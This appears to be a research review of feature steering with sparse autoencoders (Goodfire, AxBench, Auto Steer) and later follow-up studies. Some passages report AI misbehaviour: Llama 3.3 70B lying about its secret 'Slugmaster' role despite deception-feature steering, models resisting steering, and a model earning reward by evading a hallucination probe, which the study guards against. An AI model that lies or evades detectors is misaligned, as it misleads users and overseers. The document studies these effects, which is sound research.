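That first measurement probably used the wrong feature descriptions. In the third version, Ferrao and colleagues disclose that the original SAE had no published descriptions. A human check of the descriptions has the same results in both versions, which suggests that they came from the later SAE in both. Two SAEs number their features independently, so a description of feature 5,000 in one can't be used for feature 5,000 in the other.

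The first version's figures fit this explanation. Alignment features made up 17.0% of all features and 17.6% of those active on a typical token, while style features made up 23.5% and 24.4%. Labels assigned at random would give almost exactly this pattern. The fourfold difference could then have arisen because a few heavily used features happened to be labeled as style.

With an SAE that did have descriptions, the difference was much larger. Style features had 36.8 times the effect of alignment features in Gemma 2 2B and 4.8 times in the larger Gemma 2 9B. The team also calculated more cautious ratios of 21.7 and 3.1, assuming that features wrongly included in a group have no effect. These ratios do not account for features that the classifier missed. In a sample of 300 features from the smaller model, a human annotator marked 51 as related to alignment, and DeepSeek missed 24 of them.

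The third version therefore gives better evidence that style features matter more to the adapter. It is less clear whether this is because the preference data reward style. In Gemma 2 2B, style features account for about half of all feature activation even without the adapter. In the 9B model they account for 16 to 21%, and the difference in effect is also much smaller. The adapter may rely on style features only because the model uses them so much, and might do the same if trained for an unrelated goal. Comparing style features with equally active features of other kinds would help separate these explanations.

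Blocking the style features also had mixed effects on the tests. In the 2B model, the TruthfulQA score rose from 56.1 to 60.1, but the GSM8K score fell from 7.1 to 2.0. In the 9B model, the GSM8K score rose from zero to 18.6. The team suggests that style features are entangled with everything else in the small model and act more like noise in the larger one. This explanation fits the results, but the team proposed it after seeing them, and two models are too few to test it.

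Ferrao and colleagues name several limits of their work. SAE features may not match the model's actual computations, and nobody had scored the quality of the labels. They steered only one layer. A fixed set of features also cannot reveal a concept that ordinary fine-tuning would have created.

### Steering one feature per token

Cho and colleagues used a different method to learn steering. Their network takes Gemma's activation at each token as input and selects one feature to raise. It is trained by trial and error, with a reward of one point when Gemma answers a multiple-choice question correctly. A record with one feature per token is much easier to read than one with 95. Cho and colleagues cite Ferrao's sprint submission, *Autosteer*, as earlier work with a limited set of actions, but do not describe their method as a continuation of it.

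They also ran the kind of control missing from the tic-tac-toe experiment. On HarmBench, which tests whether a model refuses harmful requests, the score was 41.5 without steering and 49.1 with the trained network. Raising a random feature gave 45.4, and always raising the most active one gave 48.0, so most of the gain did not depend on a learned choice. The learned choice mattered more on questions designed to expose social bias in ambiguous situations, where the trained network raised the score from 60.2 to 65.9 and both simple methods lowered it slightly.

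Steering raised Gemma's MMLU score by 3.3 points, but nearly all of the gain came from preventing invalid answers. When the researchers allowed Gemma to answer only A, B, C or D, it scored 55.2 without steering and 55.6 with it.

Their work is also relevant to the problem Ferrao set out to solve. After they had fine-tuned Gemma, steering with an existing SAE still added 0.4 points on MMLU, a small gain that suggests an SAE can remain usable after some fine-tuning. *The Anatomy of Alignment* also depends on this, because Google trained the Gemma 2 2B SAEs on the base model and the team applied them to the instruction-tuned version.

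Cho and colleagues found that feature labels were a poor guide to what steering would do. Raising a feature labelled "emotional relationships" corrected some calculations of speed, while raising one labelled "mathematical notation" failed on some arithmetic. The team that steered Llama's moral judgements had the same problem with its "fairness" features.

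## How well feature steering held up after the hackathon

The sprint projects all assumed that raising and lowering SAE features is a practical way to change a model. A month later, Goodfire gave its own evidence when it described its new SAE for Llama 3.3 70B. Raising one feature could change the model's whole style of speech, but in the Andromeda example the model began to get facts wrong at only slightly higher strengths.

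In a wider check of steering quality, Goodfire had Claude 3.5 Sonnet score steered answers from 0 to 10 for coherent behaviour and relevance to the task. The check, which used target behaviours such as melancholy and anxiety, did not cover accuracy either.

Goodfire also found that a good SAE for steering may be a poor one for classification. In its experience, steering worked best with SAEs near the middle of the model that had fewer features in total and fewer active at once. It expected classifiers to do better with larger SAEs at early or late layers. The medical team at the sprint had used a single SAE for both jobs, so that SAE was probably not the best choice for at least one of them.

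### Steering against a plain prompt

In January 2025 a member of the medical team spent about a week comparing Auto Steer, Ember's automatic mode, with simply telling the model what to do. The sprint projects had not made this comparison. *Mind the Coherence Gap* tested ten goals, such as "be professional" and "be creative", with 30 prompts for each. Twenty of the prompts were general, five suited the goal and five made it harder to achieve.

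Llama 3.1 8B and Llama 3.3 70B answered prompts under five conditions: no steering, the goal added to the end of the prompt, Auto Steer, both together, and an "agentic" method. In the agentic method, Llama 3.3 70B chose three of the ten features closest to the goal and set their strengths. GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, graded every answer from 1 to 5 for coherence and behaviour. A behaviour score of 3 meant no change from normal.

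Auto Steer lowered coherence by about 0.6 points and still changed behaviour less than the plain instruction, which did not harm coherence. Combining the two gave the largest change in behaviour, a boost of about 0.4 points, but also lowered coherence. On the 70B model, the agentic method beat Auto Steer on both behaviour and coherence. It is also the closest of the five methods to what the sprint teams did by hand, so Auto Steer's results may understate what careful selection can achieve.

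When Auto Steer made Llama "more creative" and the prompt asked for a story about a magical forest, the answer began "Ideas ideas magical ideas forest ideas creative spark ideas". The chosen features may have been active on text about creativity rather than creative text, a difference Goodfire's labels would not have shown. This would help explain the loss of coherence.

The post presents its numbers as showing only the general direction of the results. The goals were arbitrary, the grading did not fully match what the test was meant to measure, and Goodfire updated its software afterwards.

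### AxBench

Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025) published a much larger comparison, *AXBENCH*, the same month. They used Gemma 2 2B and 9B with Google's public SAEs, so their results are evidence about feature steering in general, not Goodfire's version of it. At two layers in each model, they sampled 500 feature labels and used each as a concept to steer towards or detect. This should have favoured the SAEs, because every concept came with a feature that supposedly matched it.

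In the steering test, Gemma had to follow an ordinary instruction while also working the concept into its answer. A language model graded the answer 0, 1 or 2 on each of three things: whether the concept was there, whether the answer followed the instruction, and whether it was fluent. The overall score is the harmonic mean:

score = 3 / (1/concept + 1/instruction + 1/fluency)

If any grade is 0, the score is 0. *Steering LLMs?* (Jørgensen and Hansen, 2026) gives examples from a later run of the same test. With a China feature turned up, Gemma answered a question about places to visit in Montgomery, Alabama, with a guide to Beijing. The answer got 2 for the concept and 1 for fluency but 0 for the instruction, so it scored 0. With an alcohol feature turned up, Gemma correctly translated "good evening" into French and then added a warning to drink responsibly. That answer got grades of 2, 2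 and 1, for a score of 1.5.

For each concept, Wu and colleagues tried 14 steering strengths on ten instructions. They chose the strength that scored best on five of the instructions and reported its score on the other five, which keeps lucky results on the first five from inflating the reported score.

In the detection test, each method scored passages for how strongly the concept was present. The measure, AUROC, is the probability that a passage with the concept gets a higher score than a passage without it. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect detector gives 1.

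| Method | Steering (0 to 2) | Detection (AUROC) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.894 | 0.929 |
| LoRA fine-tuning | 0.615 | not tested |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.543 | 0.938 |
| Difference in means | 0.239 | 0.942 |
| SAE feature chosen by label | 0.165 | 0.695 |
| SAE feature chosen with examples | 0.157 | 0.917 |
| Linear probe | 0.098 | 0.940 |

Difference in means subtracts the average activation on texts without a concept from the average on texts with it, and steers along the resulting direction. A linear probe is a simple classifier trained on the activations. ReFT-r1, which Wu and colleagues introduced, trains one direction both to detect the concept and to steer with it.

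Prompting beat the labelled SAE feature on 94.5% of concepts, counting each tie as half a win. In the detection test, even a classifier that only counted words scored 0.914, far above the SAE features chosen by label.

Wu and colleagues also used labelled examples to pick the SAE feature that best detected each concept. The detection score rose from 0.695 to 0.917, but steering got slightly worse. The linear probe was also among the best methods for detecting concepts but among the worst for steering. The medical team had run into the same problem with its feature against recommending medical interventions.

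Wu and colleagues acknowledge that part of the SAEs' poor result comes from the feature labels. The labels came from an automatic process that tends to describe individual words and miss more abstract ideas. A feature with a wrong label can have a strong and consistent effect and still score 0, because the grader checks for the concept in the label.

### Later tests of Goodfire's features

AxBench mostly covered topics that a grader can spot in the text. In *The Secret Agenda*, DeLeeuw, Sharma and colleagues (2025) tried instead to control a behaviour, lying. They gave Llama 3.3 70B the secret role of "Slugmaster" in a game and had the other players demand to know which side it was on. Lying was the easiest way to win, and Llama falsely claimed to be a "Snail".

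The team used Goodfire's dashboard to turn features labelled as deception down to −1 and up to +1, well beyond Goodfire's suggested starting points, but Llama still lied. Turning down a feature for bananas did stop it from mentioning bananas.

The study was small and preliminary, and the team did not report how many steered games it ran. Goodfire had also removed features tied to malicious behaviour, some of which might have been useful. If the team changed features one at a time, near-duplicates of each feature could have kept the behaviour in place. The result is good evidence that somebody searching the dashboard for "deception" could not make the model honest, but weaker evidence that no combination of features would.

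*Mind the Performance Gap* (2026) also measures accuracy, which the January 2025 comparison did not. It covers 14 steering goals and 171 MMLU questions, again using Auto Steer and two Llama models. This time Auto Steer changed behaviour more than prompting, scoring 3.33 against 2.98 on the 8B model and 3.57 against 3.10 on the 70B model.

With Auto Steer, accuracy on MMLU fell from 66% to 46% on the smaller model and from 87% to 73% on the larger one. Guessing gives 25%, so the smaller model lost about half of its advantage over guessing. Its coherence score also fell, from 4.62 to 2.24. Prompting left performance about the same as with no steering. The paper describes prompting as the best overall balance but states that its results are limited to one steering method, one benchmark and one model family. Still, the loss of accuracy fits what Goodfire had seen with Andromeda, and it is large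 enough to rule out this form of Auto Steer wherever correct answers matter.

Models can also resist steering. In *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models*, McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues (2026) asked Llama 3.3 70B practical questions while turning up unrelated features. In one case, they turned up a feature for body positions and asked the model how to calculate a probability. It wrote about standing, sitting and lying down, then wrote that it had made a mistake and started again with a better answer.

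Llama 3.3 70B restarted and improved in this way in 3.8% of 4,877 steered answers. Four smaller models did so less than 1% of the time, and none of 7,892 unsteered answers contained a restart. When the prompt told Llama to get back on track if it noticed itself drifting, the share of answers with a restart rose from 7.4% to 31.7%. A developer's prompt could work against their own steering. But McKenzie and colleagues chose irrelevant features and set them high enough to spoil most first attempts, so the problem may be rarer with a mild, relevant change such as making answers shorter.

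The set-up used by McKenzie and colleagues also raises a question about where Goodfire steered. The SAE for the 70B model came from layer 50 of 80, but they got better results by adding its feature directions at layer 33. That fits Goodfire's remark that steering works best near the middle of a model. A feature's direction may still be useful even if steering with it at the SAE's own layer has a weak effect.

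### A partial answer to AxBench

In May 2026 Jørgensen and Hansen argued that AxBench had underrated SAEs because of how it chose and labelled features. They took posts from 11 Stack Exchange forums, where users tag their own questions, and looked for features that were active on posts with a given tag but not on the rest. They dropped tags with too few posts and features that seemed to have little effect on the model's output, then kept the 50 best matches.

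With these features, steering Gemma 2 9B came close to LoRA's AxBench score on several forums. LoRA had scored about 0.6 on that model, and SAE features between 0.14 and 0.19. Jørgensen and Hansen also tested 100 random features with their original labels and got results much like those of Wu and colleagues, so the large improvement probably came from the choice of features rather than a change in the test.

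Wu and colleagues write that they chose the steering strength in AxBench separately for every concept. Jørgensen and Hansen also chose a separate strength for each feature, but they present this as a change from AxBench, which they describe as using one strength for all. Their method did differ in basing each choice on about 15 instructions instead of five. They also held features at a fixed value, while Wu and colleagues added to the activation.

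According to the reply's title, SAEs can outperform simple baselines. They probably do outperform difference in means, but they do not outperform prompting, the simplest baseline. Steering got the concept into answers nearly as well as prompting did, so most of the remaining gap must come from fluency and following instructions. Jørgensen and Hansen call steering a form of "controlled damage" and expect it to be more useful for checking what a feature means than in products.

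The comparison with LoRA is also uneven, because LoRA was tested on AxBench's concepts, while the SAE features were tested on plainer ones, such as baseball. Prompting also scored higher on the plainer concepts, and LoRA might have done the same.

Jørgensen and Hansen started with features that had clear matches and then tested those. This is a bigger problem for the sprint's purposes, because a developer starts with a goal, and a suitable feature may not exist. The reply shows that a well-chosen feature can steer a model towards a topic, and it confirms that poor labels hurt SAEs' performance in AxBench. It doesn't show that SAEs contain usable features for goals such as admitting uncertainty about a disease. Jørgensen and Hansen also failed to steer Llama 3.1 8B well, although they used a different set of SAEs from Goodfire's.

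Other steering methods have since caught up with prompting on some benchmarks. *Does Steering Break Your Model?* (October 2026) finds that these gains do not necessarily hold once the comparison includes side effects on language, ability and safety. Methods that learn how to intervene tended to do less damage for the same effect than those that don't. This supports the idea behind FSRL, although FSRL itself produced unreadable answers.

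### What became of the tool

In February 2026, Goodfire added a notice to its older research pages that its SAE demo and API "have been deprecated". The notice gives no reason. That month, Goodfire's head of product, Myra Deng, said in the Latent Space podcast interview *The First Mechanistic Interpretability Frontier Lab* that the first API's steering "still fell short" of prompting and fine-tuning. She said Goodfire had gone back to work on the method.

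Deng had found SAEs less clean than expected but did not dismiss them. Probes trained on raw activations often detected hallucinations, harmful intent or personal data better than classifiers trained on SAE features. An exception was a system for finding personal data at Rakuten, a Japanese online retailer, where the training data were noisy and the SAE features generalised better. The medical team had trained its classifiers only on SAE features, so a probe on raw activations might have improved on its 60% accuracy.

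Goodfire was also still using steering. In the same interview, its engineer Mark Bissell strengthened a feature for Gen Z slang in Kimi K2, a model of about a trillion parameters, while the model was looking for a bug in some code. Kimi switched to slang and could still use its tools. The engineering was impressive, but this was another change of style, and nobody measured whether it made the debugging worse.

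McGrath raised a more basic objection to SAEs in the interview with The Cognitive Revolution. A model may represent numbers along a curve, such as a helix, while each SAE feature covers only part of the curve. A feature for "about five" is strongest at five and weaker at four and six. Changing how the model handles numbers in general would require finding and adjusting many features, when it would be more natural to change the whole curve.

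Goodfire's newer work tries to influence what a model learns during training. In Goodfire's *Intentionally designing the future of AI*, McGrath describes training a model on mathematics written in pirate language. The model gets better at mathematics and learns to talk like a pirate. SAE features can help show both effects, but simply removing the pirate direction from each update fails because the model learns the style another way.

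Goodfire has used a related approach to reduce hallucinations. A probe detects likely hallucinations and supplies the reward for reinforcement learning. The probe runs on a frozen copy of the model, which makes it harder for the model being trained to earn rewards by evading detection without becoming more accurate. Goodfire reported that the training reduced hallucinations and that the probe still worked on the trained model.

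Much of what the sprint teams used is still available in other forms. In January 2025, Goodfire released SAEs for Llama 3.1 8B and Llama 3.3 70B, but not for Llama 3 8B, the model in the sprint's quickstart notebook. The download page for the 70B SAE refers users to the Ember software for feature labels, which is of little help now.

Neuronpedia, an open-source platform for interpretability research, fills most of that gap. According to Neuronpedia's *Llama 3.3 70B, Temporal Feature Analysis, Featured Research, gpt-oss-20b*, it hosts Goodfire's 70B SAE with automatically written labels and lets users find the features that a prompt activates. It added steering on 22 November 2025, exactly one year after the hackathon began.

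Neuronpedia offers steering and SAEs for Llama 3.1 8B at seven layers between 3 and 27. A team repeating the medical project could use these to look for signs of missing knowledge outside layer 19, which Goodfire's API did not allow. Teams that don't need Llama could use Gemma Scope 2, a newer collection from Google DeepMind that Neuronpedia hosts for ten Gemma 3 models.
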